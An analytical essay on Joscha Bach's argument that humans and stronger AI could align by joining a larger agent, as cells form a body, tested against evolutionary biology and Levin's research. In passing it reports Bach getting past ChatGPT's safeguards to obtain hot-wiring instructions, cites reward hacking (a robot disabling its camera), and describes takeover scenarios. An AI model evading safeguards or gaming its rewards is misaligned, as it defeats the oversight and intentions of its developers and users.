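# Joscha Bach's comparison of AI alignment with cells forming an organism

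## What Bach claims and where he says it

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, argues that humans could live alongside AI systems far more capable than themselves in roughly the way that cells live together in a body, as parts of one larger agent whose purposes they all serve. His argument is about AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue aims compatible with those of the people it affects. Most proposals work on the system from outside, by training it on human judgements, limiting what it may do or regulating the companies that build it. Bach expects such measures to fail with a system that understands the world better than its makers do, and he looks to biology for a relationship between humans and AI that would last.

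Bach has made this case in conversation, mostly on podcasts between 2022 and 2026, rather than in a single formal paper. Its parts are spread across several hours of discussion that also covers consciousness, religion, money and the inner life of trees.

Bach's earlier research dealt with motivation as much as with intelligence. He created MicroPsi, a cognitive architecture (a software model of how the parts of a mind fit together), to study how emotion, motivation and thought affect one another. Intel has described him as a principal researcher working on artificial intelligence at Intel Labs. In *EP 334 Worldviews*, the podcast host Jim Rutt introduced him as founder, chairman and chief scientist of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness. *How a Spiritual Worldview Explains Consciousness* (Bach, 2025) describes the institute as a nonprofit he started to find out how organisms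 grow minds and to recreate the principles behind that process.

Bach's argument about alignment draws on his work on motivation. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, he attributes human behaviour to hundreds of physiological needs, probably dozens of social ones and a few cognitive ones, which steer people until they learn to act for higher goals. On this view, no single setting makes a person cooperative, and alignment depends on what a mind comes to care about.

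### Agents and coherence

Bach uses "agent" to mean a system that models possible futures and acts to control which of them happens. In an example he gave Rutt, a hungry person who wants to have eaten by a certain hour gets up, looks for one kind of food and, not finding it, looks for another. The future this person has in mind explains all these actions better than the act of getting up does. The definition doesn't require a brain or a single body, so Bach can apply it to a company or a state as well as to an animal.

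Coherence means that many parts behave as if they were one thing. Bach's standard example is the human body, a few trillion cells that together look like one creature to everyone, including the person they make up.

Bach says that when smaller agents become coherent with each other, they form an agent on the next level, as cells form a body and people form a company. He treats this as a matter of degree, so a family or a shared house becomes an agent to the extent that its members act for the good of the whole. The members may then become replaceable by others who can fill the same role.

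### The argument in four lines

1. An organism is a pattern of communication among cells.
2. People form next-level agents in a similar way.
3. Neither coercion nor trade will bind an AI much stronger than its makers.
4. So humans and AI must come to share a larger agent's purposes.

Bach's claims about organisms and groups of people describe the world as he thinks it already is, and give him two cases in which separate agents have come to work together. His claim about coercion and trade is a forecast about a machine that nobody has built, and he uses it to rule out alternatives to shared purpose. The "must" in his conclusion is conditional. He told Fridman that an AI will have to share purposes with people if people want to coexist with it.

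Bach's conclusion follows only if coercion and trade are the only alternatives to the bond that works among cells and among people, and if that bond is also possible between people and machines. The second condition is harder to accept because both of his examples are biological.

### The record, 2022 to 2026

The earliest of the conversations is with Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who studies how cells cooperate to build and repair bodies. It took place on Curt Jaimungal's podcast *Theories of Everything*, and Tufts University's *Media* page dates it to 9 November 2022. The biological material was already under discussion by then, since the chapter list in Lifeboat Foundation's *The Global Mind, Collective Intelligence, Agency, and Morphogenesis* has headings on the cell functioning as a neuron, on software as a control pattern and on Bach's difficulties with the notion of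 goals. The headings don't show which of the two men argued what, and none of them mentions alignment. Levin has stayed involved with the project, and his website lists a talk at a conference of Bach's institute on 30 May 2026.

Bach introduced alignment in *Currents 083* (2023), an episode of The Jim Rutt Show dated 28 February 2023, when ChatGPT was three months old. He described three approaches to Rutt. One adjusts a model's output to match human values, though its advocates tend to assume their own values are universal. Another regulates the effects of AI on jobs, politics and existing industries. The third, which he linked to the effective altruism movement, mostly aims to delay AI research, because its supporters worry about an AI that discovers its own motives. He thought all three were limited because a sufficiently intelligent system would get past any of them.

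Bach makes his own proposal in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 083*, which remains its fullest statement. He says people align with each other through force, exchange and love. Where only force and exchange exist, he argues, a much stronger AI has no reason to keep humans alive and might as well cover their farmland with solar cells to power itself. By love he means finding that others serve the same next-level agent and cooperating with them for its sake. He hopes to define this precisely enough to build it.

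Bach takes the structure from the medieval Catholic philosopher Thomas Aquinas. He reads four of Aquinas's virtues (temperance, justice, prudence and courage) as policies that any rational agent, even a sociopath, would do well to follow. He reads the other three as policies for merging into a larger agent. Faith is the willingness to serve that agent, love is the discovery of others who serve it too, and hope is the willingness to invest in it before it exists and can give anything back. This is a modern engineer's reading, and it removes God from virtues that Aquinas directed towards God. Bach's argument depends on whether the three policies work for machines, not on whether his reading is historically accurate.

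At the end of the same interview, Bach compares neurons with employees. He says a neuron is a small animal in its own right, and its neighbours regulate it much as people in a company regulate each other, on the basis of a shared purpose. A neuron that keeps doing the wrong thing will probably starve, or the organism will kill it. This is hard to reconcile with his use of cells as the model for a bond beyond coercion and trade, since here they must work for their food and can be killed if they fail.

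In episode 392 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released in August 2023, Bach sorted people's fears about AI by stage of personal development, using a scheme he had adapted from the psychologist Robert Kegan. People who take their opinions from their group fear an AI with the wrong opinions. People who reason for themselves fear an AI with the wrong goal, which might turn everybody into paperclips. People who have understood that they can choose their own identity worry that AI will not reach the same understanding fast enough.

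He then discussed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers that rate well. Bach does not believe that this can hardwire values into an AI that can supply its own source code, since such a system could become whatever it is possible for it to be. But being able to rewrite its values does not give an agent a reason to do so, and an agent that already cares about something has a motive to protect that care when it edits itself. Instead, Bach suggested to Fridman that people research how to "formalize love" and build it into machines. He thought that the AI would probably also have to be conscious, so that it could relate to the human way of existing.

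In the Fridman interview, Bach also uses the phrase "the longest game" to mean acting to keep complex, interesting order going for as long as possible. Cancer is his example of a short game. A tumour flourishes for a while and then, in nearly every case, dies with the body it has destroyed. With this comparison, he can explain, without appealing to human interests in particular, what would be wrong with an AI that displaced everything around it.

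On 22 June 2025 Jack Roycroft-Sherry interviewed Bach about what Bach jokingly calls "cyber animism". The interview contains his longest account of the claims about organisms and groups. Bach thinks that what other cultures call a spirit is self-organising software that runs on living tissue. He says that every cell can send conditional messages to its neighbours, and that neurons just do this faster over long distances. A multicellular body can therefore process information in arbitrary ways if its cells come to share a language and a system of rewards, and Bach expects evolution to have exploited this. He then described families, villages, movements and nation states in the same way.

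The problem of controlling a stronger AI hardly came up. When Roycroft-Sherry asked whether conscious AI would be valuable, Bach said he was not wise enough to decide, and that conscious AI was almost inevitable in any case. Two years earlier he had told Fridman that building it should be the primary goal.

The most recent of these conversations is The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 334 Worldviews* (26 February 2026). Rutt asked where meaning and values come from if the self is a kind of simulation. Bach answered that they come from people being social, and described human beings as "multicellular at this next level". A member of a family can shift from asking what the family offers to asking what it needs. When groups have to justify their purposes to each other, they look for the aims of a still larger agent they could all belong to. Bach extends this series to the best agent that everyone could enact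 together, which he says is traditionally called God.

This added to the earlier interviews an account of how groups with different purposes might find common ones. An alliance between humans and machines would also need common purposes, but Bach did not apply the account to AI on that occasion. Two of the main statements of the argument come from conversations with Rutt, a friendly host who disclosed that he is chairman emeritus of Bach's institute and considers himself a colleague.

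### What Bach asserts and what he only entertains

Bach makes his most definite claim about organisms. He told Roycroft-Sherry that saying software runs on a body is "not an analogy"; "it's literally the same thing". He uses "software" to mean a causal pattern that stays the same when its parts change. A program can run on different transistors, money remains money when it moves from coins to computer accounts, and a mind can recruit a new neuron when an old one dies. He acknowledges one large difference. Programmers write computer software from beginning to end for reliable machines, whereas the software in organisms grows from a seed and has to correct the errors of very unreliable parts.

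Bach varies in how literally he speaks about societies. In the same interview, he says society is a software, qualified with "you could say", and calls the comparison between a state growing from a few founders and a tree growing from a seed "a very good analogy". By 2026 he says people are "actually" multicellular. A reader can accept his literal claim about bodies without accepting it about nations, and his own phrasing allows for that distinction.

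Bach told Rutt in 2023 that he thought love was ultimately the only sustainable hope for aligning artificial agents. He cited no experiment to support this opinion, and the formal theory of love he wants is still a proposal for research.

Bach hedged two separate ideas in the Fridman interview much more heavily. The first is that plants, fungi and animals might exchange information through a slow "biological internet", which could even account for reports of telepathy. He called this "completely speculative" and said he didn't know whether any of it was true. The second is that a self-improving AI might spread into every material that can compute, including living bodies, until all minds merge into one. He called this "just a vague possibility". Later in the conversation, he suspected that humans could well become part of something larger, "if we're lucky".

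He had sounded surer in February 2023, when he told Rutt that once intelligence spreads beyond digital hardware there will be a planetary mind, a single connected system of information processing, and that it will probably integrate the minds it finds. Even with Fridman, he suspected that the natural outcome was for separate AIs to merge into one. His confidence in the merger varies between passages, and "vague possibility" is his least confident description of it.

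The Jim Rutt Show labels its 2023 transcript as rough and unrevised, and one apparent error changes Bach's meaning. Directly after the remark about integrating other minds, he describes the planetary mind waking up angry and wiping the slate clean. The transcript joins the two thoughts with "thus", which makes the catastrophe a prediction. The sense of the passage calls for "unless", which would make it the exception that Bach hopes to prevent.

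The four-line argument requires only that humans and AI belong to some larger agent and act for its sake, so it does not depend on the merger. By Bach's definition, a family, firm or state with AI systems among its members would qualify. A single planetary mind is the most extreme form such an agent could take. Someone who finds that prospect absurd or appalling still has to answer the claim that neither force nor payment will control a much stronger AI.

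## How cells come to act as one organism

Bach's account of the body begins with messages between neighbouring cells. A cell passes chemicals to one it touches, the second cell reacts according to its own state, and its reaction becomes a message to the next. Neurons send messages faster because their long fibres, called axons, "telegraph" information between distant cells, as Bach put it on The Jim Rutt Show in 2023. A tree has only signals that pass slowly from each cell to the one beside it.

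In Bach's account, each cell responds only to what reaches it, a condition he calls radical locality, so the body's order has to come from many local responses. He told Roycroft-Sherry that a genome cannot hold a wiring plan for the brain, because too many connections would have to be right. He compares the genome to a set of hints that make some cell types form before others, and the cells organize the rest among themselves. That would explain why an organism with a few mutations usually still has a working brain or nose. It would also fit experiments he mentions on mouse embryos, in which a piece of cortex moved to another region took on that region's function.

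Local responses add up to one agent only if they are coherent. Bach thinks a body gives its cells a shared language and rewards much as a government trains its people to work toward the same goals. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said a neuron's reward would have to be an input that neither feeds nor harms it, but indicates whether it has just done well and how to change. A neuron with such an input can be trained, and some of the messages it exchanges can then serve to manage other cells.

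He also compares the mind to an orchestra of about fifty brain areas. In a conversation published by Intel, he said the players could manage free jazz just by responding to their neighbours, and that the conductor is there to create coherence. Bach seems to regard the conductor as itself a pattern among the players, which would make it compatible with radical locality. In the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Conversation between Joscha Bach, Chris Fields, and Michael Levin*, he described consciousness as something that spreads through a trainable but chaotic material and imposes an administration on it, until the material acts as a single agent. He added that he has no tested formal definition of coherence, but thinks of it roughly as reducing the conflicts between a mind's different models.

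All this works only if cells accept the training. Animal cells descend from free-living microbes that competed with their neighbours for food, and most cells in a body die without leaving descendants outside it. Bach says that evolution should find an architecture in which cells cooperate. Evolutionary biologists have a more specific explanation for this cooperation, and communication is not the main part of it.

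### Why a cell gives up its own descendants

Nearly every animal grows from one fertilised egg, so its cells carry the same genes, apart from mutations. A liver cell that stops dividing can still pass on its genes by helping the egg or sperm cells that carry copies of them. Bach mentions growth from a single cell when he describes a tree, but he focuses on the later cells following the same rules. Biologists emphasise shared ancestry, which gives the cells almost no genetic reason to compete.

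The British biologist W. D. Hamilton turned this reasoning into an inequality in 1964. A gene for helping others tends to spread when

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is relatedness, which measures how much more likely the two are to share a gene than two individuals drawn at random. Suppose the helper loses 1 offspring and the recipient gains 3.

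| Relatedness | Relatedness × benefit | Cost | Does helping spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cells of one clone) | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.25 (half-siblings) | 0.75 | 1 | No |
| 0 (no more alike than strangers) | 0 | 1 | No |

With these numbers, relatedness has to exceed one third. A body mixed evenly from four unrelated clones would average 0.25, which is too low. At zero relatedness, the inequality rules out only help that leaves the helper worse off, so unrelated partners can still cooperate when the helper benefits overall. The inequality describes which genes spread over generations, and it applies whether or not the helper can recognise its relatives or want anything.

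Most animals strengthen their cells' common interest by setting reproductive cells apart early in development. After that, a skin cell's descendants die with the body, however fast it multiplies. Plants set their reproductive cells apart much later, so a mutation in a growing shoot can end up in the seeds. But rigid walls keep plant cells from moving around, which helps explain why plant tumours rarely spread.

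Bodies also rely on cells that kill themselves. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* makes 1,090 body cells as it develops, and 131 of them die at predictable points. Human fingers separate because the cells between them die. Many vertebrate cells self-destruct unless their neighbours keep sending them survival signals, and many young neurons die because they don't get enough of a protein that their target cells supply. Bach's remark that a misbehaving neuron will probably starve or be killed is therefore roughly accurate.

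Other defences deal with cells that multiply when they shouldn't. A protein called p53 can stop a cell with damaged DNA from dividing or trigger its death, and immune cells destroy some of the abnormal cells they meet. Shared descent removes most of the conflict between cells, but mutation brings some of it back, so evolution has kept a good deal of enforcement even among cells that are nearly identical.

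### Yeast that stays together and amoebae that cheat

Biologists have watched simple multicellular bodies evolve in the laboratory. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, William Ratcliff and colleagues (2012) started ten populations of single-celled yeast. Each day they let the yeast settle and moved only what had reached the bottom of the tube to fresh food. This favoured mutants that formed clumps, because clumps sink faster than single cells. Within 60 days, branching clusters that look like snowflakes had taken over in all ten populations.

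The clusters form because daughter cells stay attached to their mothers, so the cells in each snowflake are related. When a cluster grows large enough, a branch breaks off and starts a new one. In lines that had evolved bigger clusters, more cells died by a process resembling programmed death, and Ratcliff's team proposed that the dead cells created weak points where branches could break. Later work attributed the breaks more to mechanical strain in the crowded branches. By 2023, after about 3,000 generations, some lines grown without oxygen had produced clusters visible to the naked eye and about 20,000 times the size of the first snowflakes.

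These yeast cells stuck together, which kept relatives together and let natural selection act on whole clusters. They became a group without first acquiring a common language or a system of rewards, whereas Bach describes nearly the reverse order. A snowflake yeast cluster is not an agent in his sense, though, since nothing suggests that it models possible futures. The experiment bears on how cells come to share a fate, and Bach is more interested in what they can compute once they do.

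Unlike the yeast, the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* has cells that communicate with each other. They live alone in the soil and eat bacteria. When food runs out, they signal each other with pulses of a chemical, and tens of thousands crawl together into a single slug. About a fifth of them then die to form a stalk, which lifts the others up as spores. Because the slug forms by gathering cells instead of growing from one, it can contain unrelated clones.

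Joan Strassmann, Yong Zhu and David Queller (2000) mixed pairs of clones from a wild population and used genetic markers to find out which clone's cells became spores. In half of the mixtures, one clone produced clearly more than its share of the spores and left the other to supply more of the stalk. The cheating clones had responded to the same chemical signal as the others and joined the same slug.

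This kind of cheating does not ruin the species, apparently because the amoebae in a fruiting body are so closely related. Owen Gilbert and colleagues (2007) estimated relatedness within wild fruiting bodies at about 0.98, so most amoebae that die in a stalk benefit near-identical cells. Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues (2011) evolved amoebae in the laboratory while keeping relatedness low. Under these conditions, mutants spread by exploiting the others and could no longer build a proper fruiting body by themselves. A companion experiment indicated that such mutants arise too rarely to take over where relatedness is high.

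The amoebae are a problem for Bach's comparison with government because they have a shared signal and project but still exploit each other when their genetic interests differ. Bach asks for shared rewards as well as a shared language, but he says little about what would stop a cell from collecting the reward without doing the work.

### How a group of cells can have a goal

Levin, a Tufts biologist who has repeatedly discussed this subject with Bach, studies what cells can do once they cooperate. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe any agent by its "cognitive light cone", the size in space and time of the largest goal it can pursue. A goal here is a state that a system works to restore after a disturbance, as a thermostat does with room temperature. A single cell manages conditions over a few thousandths of a millimetre and a few minutes.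 Cells that share electrical signals can together restore the shape of a whole organ, as they do when an axolotl, a kind of salamander, regrows a limb.

Their best example is the kidney tubule of the newt, a tiny pipe whose wall is normally eight to ten cells around. Researchers can produce newts with extra copies of the genome. These newts have larger cells, and fewer of them form a tubule of the usual size. When the cells are very large, a single cell bends around on itself, leaving the channel in the middle. Because the body reaches the same shape through a different mechanical process, it is hard to describe each cell as following a fixed list of steps.

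*Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for cells to act as one organism without a central controller. The larger system changes the conditions around its parts so that each part, by following its local gradient, moves the whole towards the system's goal. Levin gave Bach a bacterial example in their podcast conversation. Some films of bacteria show waves of potassium coordinating feeding across the colony, so that the cells at the edge do not take all the food and starve those inside.

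Levin's laboratory found more direct evidence for electrical control in planarian flatworms. Fallon Durant, Levin and colleagues (2017) cut off the worms' heads and tails and kept the middle pieces for three days in a chemical that blocks the electrical connections between cells. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end. Most of the others grew into normal-looking worms, but when the team cut those worms again, in plain water, about a quarter of the new pieces also became two-headed. The researchers traced the hidden change to the pattern of voltage across the body, and they could restore normal regrowth by altering the voltage.

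So a worm's electrical state can carry information about its body plan that is not apparent from its genes or present shape. This doesn't settle whether the cells "remember" a two-headed goal, because a switch with more than one stable setting would produce the same results, and Durant and colleagues describe the mechanism as a switch.

Levin's group makes a stronger claim about flatworms in barium. Barium blocks potassium channels and destroys the worms' heads, but after the activity of a handful of genes changes, the worms grow new heads that tolerate it. Hartl and colleagues argue that the worms had no time to find those genes by trial and error among tens of thousands, and must have used some general method of solving problems. But the worms' ancestors may well have met other stresses that upset the voltage of their cells. If so, an inherited response to such stresses could be enough,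 and the trial and error would have happened during evolution.

In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) acknowledge that researchers are fighting "cognition wars" over claims like this. They propose to settle them with a score, the logarithm of the ratio between the effort a random search would take and the effort the organism actually takes. A score of 2 means that the organism did a hundred times better than chance. The score makes comparisons possible, but researchers still have to define the random search, and inherited shortcuts can raise the score as much as problem-solving on the spot. Pezzulo and Levin disclose that Levin's laboratory receives research money from Astonishing Labs, a company that hopes to work on bio-inspired AI.

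### Cancer as cheating or as a smaller self

Most evolutionary biologists treat cancer as natural selection inside the body. A cell acquires mutations that let it escape the body's controls on division or ignore signals that would normally make it die. Its descendants inherit these mutations and outgrow their neighbours. In game theory models, such cells are cheats that take the benefits of the body but stop contributing to it. Selection also explains why a tumour that shrinks under a drug often grows back from a few cells that happened to resist it.

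Levin thinks "selfish" is the wrong word for cancer cells. In Theories of Everything's *Consciousness, Biology, Universal Mind, Emergence, Cancer Research* (2024), he says that all agents act in their own interest, but the size of the self can change, and cancer cells "just have smaller selves". A cell in an electrical network works towards the shape of an organ. If it loses the connection, its goals shrink to those of a microbe, and it treats the rest of the body as its surroundings.

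The difference matters for treatment, because a cell with a shrunken self might be reconnected instead of killed. Levin told Jaimungal that his laboratory had put powerful human cancer genes into frog embryos, left the resulting proteins in place and kept the affected cells in close electrical contact with their neighbours. The cells made normal skin and muscle. Brook Chernet and Levin (2013) had earlier found an abnormal voltage at the sites of tumour-like growths in frogs before the growths were visible, and got significantly fewer growths when they added ion channels that corrected it. Beatrice Mintz and Karl Illmensee reported in 1975 that tumour cells injected into early mouse embryos had become part of healthy animals.

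These results make it hard to argue that a cancer gene alone determines what a cell will do. They are still compatible with the evolutionary account, which could easily be combined with Levin's view. A cell that loses contact with other cells might begin to act independently, and selection would then favour the descendants that continue to do so. Embryos are also unusually good at making abnormal cells behave normally. An adult's tumour may respond much less after years of mutation and selection.

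Bach's description of cancer as a short game, which ends when the body dies, fits either view. He told Fridman that there were exceptions, such as the infectious cancers that "eradicated" the Tasmanian devils. These cancers are real, but the devils, though endangered, still live wild across most of Tasmania. Biologists first noticed the facial tumours in 1996. Devils pass them on by biting, and the tumour cells themselves grow in the next animal. Calum Cunningham and colleagues (2021) estimated that the number of devils fell from about 53,000 in 1996 to about 17,000 in 2020.

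The exception deserves more attention than Bach gives it. A venereal cancer that began in a single dog thousands of years ago has long outlived that dog by passing to others, and it still spreads around the world. Exploiting the larger system is therefore a short-lived strategy only for a parasite that cannot move to another host.

### What is standard and what is conjecture

Biologists would accept much of what Bach says about cells. Cells of all kinds exchange signals, bodies take shape largely through local interactions, and neurons use ion channels that are far older than brains. His emphasis is unusual, though, because he explains a body's unity by communication among its cells and says little about the shared descent and policing that make this communication trustworthy.

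There is also fairly good evidence that cells outside the brain can store information. The neuroscientist Nikolay Kukushkin told Middlebrooks (2025) that kidney cells form memories the same way neurons do. In his experiments, four spaced pulses of a chemical switched on a memory-related gene more strongly, and for longer, than one continuous pulse, much as spaced study works better than cramming. Scientific American describes an experiment in which Levin trained flatworms to cross a rough surface for food and then cut off their heads. After two weeks the tails had grown new heads, and these worms went for food on the rough surface sooner than untrained worms did. But a lasting chemical change in a kidney cell is memory only in a limited sense. Calling it cognition, or saying that tissues have goals and selves, means taking Levin's side in an unresolved dispute.

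Johannes Jaeger rejects the computational part of this account. In The Transmitter's *Johannes Jaeger explains why we should care*, he holds that agency depends on being alive, because organisms must constantly rebuild themselves and judge what matters for their survival. Bach's statement that organisms are literally software is a philosophical position that the flatworm experiments do not settle. Someone could accept everything Levin's laboratory has measured and still agree with Jaeger.

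The idea that plants have minds is conjecture. Plants do send signals, and a bite on one leaf can trigger defences in distant leaves within minutes. Paco Calvo, who studies plant behaviour at the University of Murcia, regards plants as organisms with memories and feelings, a view that Nautilus notes conflicts with the leading theory of cognition. Bach talks of plant spirits, but he told Roycroft-Sherry that a tree's signals might be too slow and noisy to hold a coherent state, in which case the tree would be more like a robot vacuum cleaner with fixed routines. In 2026 he told Rutt that a bacterium is probably not conscious, though he did not know how to measure this.

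Bach's institute hopes to study the question with computer models. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025) proposes to study how a group of simple learning systems that exchange messages might develop a shared model of the group. If this succeeded, it would provide a working example of Bach's idea of coherence. It would not show whether a tree has such a model, and it would leave out the problem that real cells had to solve unless the simulated units could gain by cheating.

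## From cells to people and AI

Bach thinks people become parts of a larger agent when they change what they identify with, and his main example is parenthood. On The Jim Rutt Show in 2023, he said that a new parent turns from a single-celled being into a multicellular one that extends through time. The parent is now the part of the family line responsible for it today, and has aims that may bring no personal pleasure and may outlast the parent's life. In The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, he adds that such aims can override what anyone in the family wants. For example, a child who needs a dentist goes to one even if nobody in the family feels like it.

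Tribes hold together through reputation and personal bonds. A state needs millions of strangers to act together, and Bach thinks they can because they serve an agent that exists only through their joint activity. He says most atheists he knows still do this, serving civilisation much as their grandparents served God.

In Bach's account, companies are agents too. He calls Intel, his former employer, sentient, meaning that it has a good model of what it is, what it does and what it values, but he doesn't think it is conscious. People do most of the thinking at Intel, but he says other information-processing systems could in principle take over their roles, so his account doesn't require a company's members to be human.

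Such groups also run on rewards. Bach told Rutt in 2026 that money is a kind of artificial dopamine for people and organisations, and that it becomes destructive when it overrides trust and other loyalties. In the Future of Life Institute's *Joscha Bach and Anthony Aguirre on Digital Physics* (2021), he told Aguirre, a physicist, that institutions don't die as people do, so their incentives gradually diverge from their original purpose. He gave the US Food and Drug Administration as an example. His account implies that a next-level agent can stop serving the people who make it up. He saw this divergence as one reason to prefer several AIs to a single one, since people could let each of them expire and then decide what should replace it.

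### Why force, trade and training would fail

A group can use force only on members that it can overpower. Bach told Aguirre that if a system smarter than its makers is not already aligned with them, they probably won't be able to align it later, at least in the long run. The night after ChatGPT came out, he and some friends got around its limits in about an hour, using prompts that made it explain how to hot-wire cars. This is weak evidence about whether a machine could outwit a careful filter, because ChatGPT's filter was crude and it was people who got around it.

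Rutt wondered whether a sense of fairness might restrain an AI. He mentioned experiments in which a monkey works happily for cucumber until it sees its neighbour get grapes. Bach replied that fairness depends on a balance of power. Monkeys that take too much have to live with others who can retaliate, whereas nobody calls a mountain lion unfair for eating a rabbit.

Bach has a different complaint about training on human feedback. He told The Inside View that people lie either to gain an advantage or because they fear punishment, and that developers give a model the second reason when they penalise it for revealing what it has learned. The model learns which answers are penalised but not why they are wrong. Bach, who grew up in East Germany, doesn't admire people who behave well only because of rewards and punishments, and he wants AI systems that can work out for themselves what is right.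 His interviewer objected that a model needs some pressure to learn anything, so the question is which pressure to apply. Bach, a vegetarian, replied that he wouldn't punish his children for starting to eat meat. This doesn't answer the objection, because children are born with social feelings that an AI's designers would have to supply.

To see how trade fails, suppose a person needs 20 units of resources a day to live (an invented figure), and an AI has a job that either a person or a machine could do. The AI will pay a person no more than the cheapest machine would cost.

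| Daily cost of the cheapest machine | Most the AI would pay a person | Person's upkeep | Can the person live on the wage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 20 | Yes |
| 25 | 25 | 20 | Just |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | No |

The principle of comparative advantage, which economists might raise in reply, is that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. It doesn't guarantee that the weaker party's gains will cover the cost of food, which rises if farmland is worth more to the AI as a site for solar cells.

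A better reply is that people who owned the land could rent it to the AI and live on the rent, however little their work was worth. This would work only as long as the AI respected their ownership, and Bach doubts that any law could make it do so. His case against trade therefore depends partly on his case against force.

### Love as a set of policies

Bach's alternative is love in the operational sense that he takes from Aquinas. Restated as policies, the seven virtues run as follows.

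| Virtue | Policy |
|---|---|
| Temperance | Regulate yourself, and avoid indulging in what harms you |
| Justice | Keep your dealings with other agents fair |
| Prudence | Pick the right goals and use strategies that reach them |
| Courage | Act on your understanding, with a balance between exploring and using what you know |
| Faith | Be willing to serve the next-level agent |
| Love | Find others who serve it, and coordinate with them |
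| Hope | Invest in it before it exists and can repay you |

Bach thinks the strong don't have to treat the weak fairly, so temperance, justice, prudence and courage offer people little protection from a much stronger AI. He relies on faith, love and hope for that protection.

Bach has not set out the mathematics, but a small invented example suggests how faith, love and hope might work. Two agents can each contribute 1 unit to a project that yields 3 if both contribute and nothing otherwise. Faith makes each agent care about the total, whoever receives it. If *p* is the chance that the other agent contributes, contributing changes the expected total by 3*p* − 1, which is a gain when *p* is above one third. Love, in the sense of finding out who else cares about the total, raises *p*. Hope means contributing before the project has produced anything. A convincing liar could also raise *p*, so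 the policies work only among agents that can tell whether the others are sincere.

Bach told Rutt that an AI could love in this sense only if it were self-aware and able to recognise agency at a higher level than its own. If it then discovered a purpose it shared with people, it would negotiate with them. In Bach's view, self-awareness grows out of a loop in which a system acts, observes the result and forms new intentions. He thought GPT-3 lacked this loop. AI agents that run code and respond to the results now have a limited version of it.

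Consciousness is a less certain requirement. In the same interview, Bach said that a machine might never need consciousness like ours, because fast hardware can produce coherence in other ways. The main reason to want it would then be the machine's relationship with people, where similarity matters. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that intuitive empathy requires minds built quite similarly. As a child he could not connect with most other children, and he found close friends only at a school for mathematics. People whose minds differ can still connect by learning how the other kind of mind works, but an AI would differ from every human far more than Bach differed from his classmates.

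All this assumes that an AI can care about something. Kiefer (2025) argues in *On the possibility of deep alignment* that current kinds of digital systems cannot. In a living thing, small-scale random fluctuations affect what it does next, and even its basic drives can change. A digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations to run its program correctly. Kiefer concludes that a simulated agent follows an objective without having desires, and he thinks this explains reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for detecting no mess might turn off its camera.

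Bach would reject the premise. In an argument with Rutt about a different theory, he said that an ordinary computer can imitate a brain-like machine step by step and give the same answers. If that is right, a program could reproduce whatever the fluctuations contribute. Kiefer offers no experiment that would settle the matter, and he accepts that on his account even plankton are "deeply aligned" with human beings. He doubts that simulated agents will become successful schemers, but allows that one could in theory learn to commandeer resources. So if Kiefer is right about desire, Bach's remedy would not work, but much of the problem would remain.

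### What holds people together

Kinship, a shared fate and policing hold a body's cells together, whereas in Bach's account people join a larger agent because they see that they share a purpose. Roy Baumeister, a social psychologist, doubts that the two processes are the same. In Thoughtforms Life's *Conversation between Adam Omary, Roy Baumeister, and Michael Levin*, he attributes human groups to safety in numbers, shared information, the division of labour and economies of scale. Each of these benefits the individual member, so Baumeister attributes groups largely to what Bach would call transactional relationships.

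Levin replied that this matched what he sees in cells, but he described a bond between cells that people don't have. When one cell sends another a chemical signal, the receiver can tell that the message came from outside and may ignore it. Electrical connections called gap junctions join the insides of two cells directly. A trace of an event in one cell then reaches its neighbour with no sign of where it came from, and the neighbour reacts as if the event had happened to both. Levin thinks cells that share memories this way cannot even consider betraying each other. A person can understand a group's purpose and still keep a private interest, and so could an AI.

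Levin also proposed a test of whether a group is an agent in its own right. A rat can learn that pressing a lever brings food, although no single cell in its body both touches the lever and receives the food. If a group of people could likewise learn something that none of its members knew, there would be better reason to treat it as one mind. Levin's laboratory began a similar experiment on an ant colony but didn't finish it, and Baumeister knew of no such experiment on people.

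Bach's most persuasive example of love is the bond between mother and child, which Hamilton's inequality explains without assuming any insight into a shared purpose. People also love adopted children and die for countries full of strangers. Human attachment probably extends beyond kin because humans, unlike AI, evolved in small groups, where helping a neighbour often meant helping a relative or someone who would return the favour.

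Cooperation among strangers often needs enforcement too. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had students play an investment game in groups of four that changed after every round. Each unit a player put into the common pot paid 0.4 to every member, so the group gained while the contributor lost. Contributions declined when players could not punish free riders, and rose when players could pay to fine them.

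Bach accepts enforcement in his own life. He told The Inside View that his family is nonviolent because the parents hold a monopoly on violence, and that his taxes pay for police who may punish him for speeding, which gets everybody home sooner. He also compares the body to a government that trains its cells. These views are consistent if he objects to coercion only where it cannot work. Drivers can agree to a speed limit because the police are stronger than any one driver, but nobody could police a much stronger AI. Love would then have to work without the enforcement that supports it in bodies, families and states, and Bach gives no example of a lasting union where it has.

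### Partners that were never kin

An egalitarian merger is a better biological precedent for Bach's idea than the cells of a body. In 1997 the biologist Queller distinguished between fraternal and egalitarian mergers in the history of life. A fraternal merger joins relatives, such as the cells of an animal. An egalitarian merger joins unlike partners that both keep reproducing, and each supplies something the other lacks.

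Mitochondria, which provide most of the usable energy in human cells, came from an egalitarian merger. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria, some of which began living inside a very different microbe well over a billion years ago. Plants, animals and fungi all descend from that partnership. So unrelated organisms with different abilities can become a single organism, which is roughly what Bach hopes humans and AI will do.

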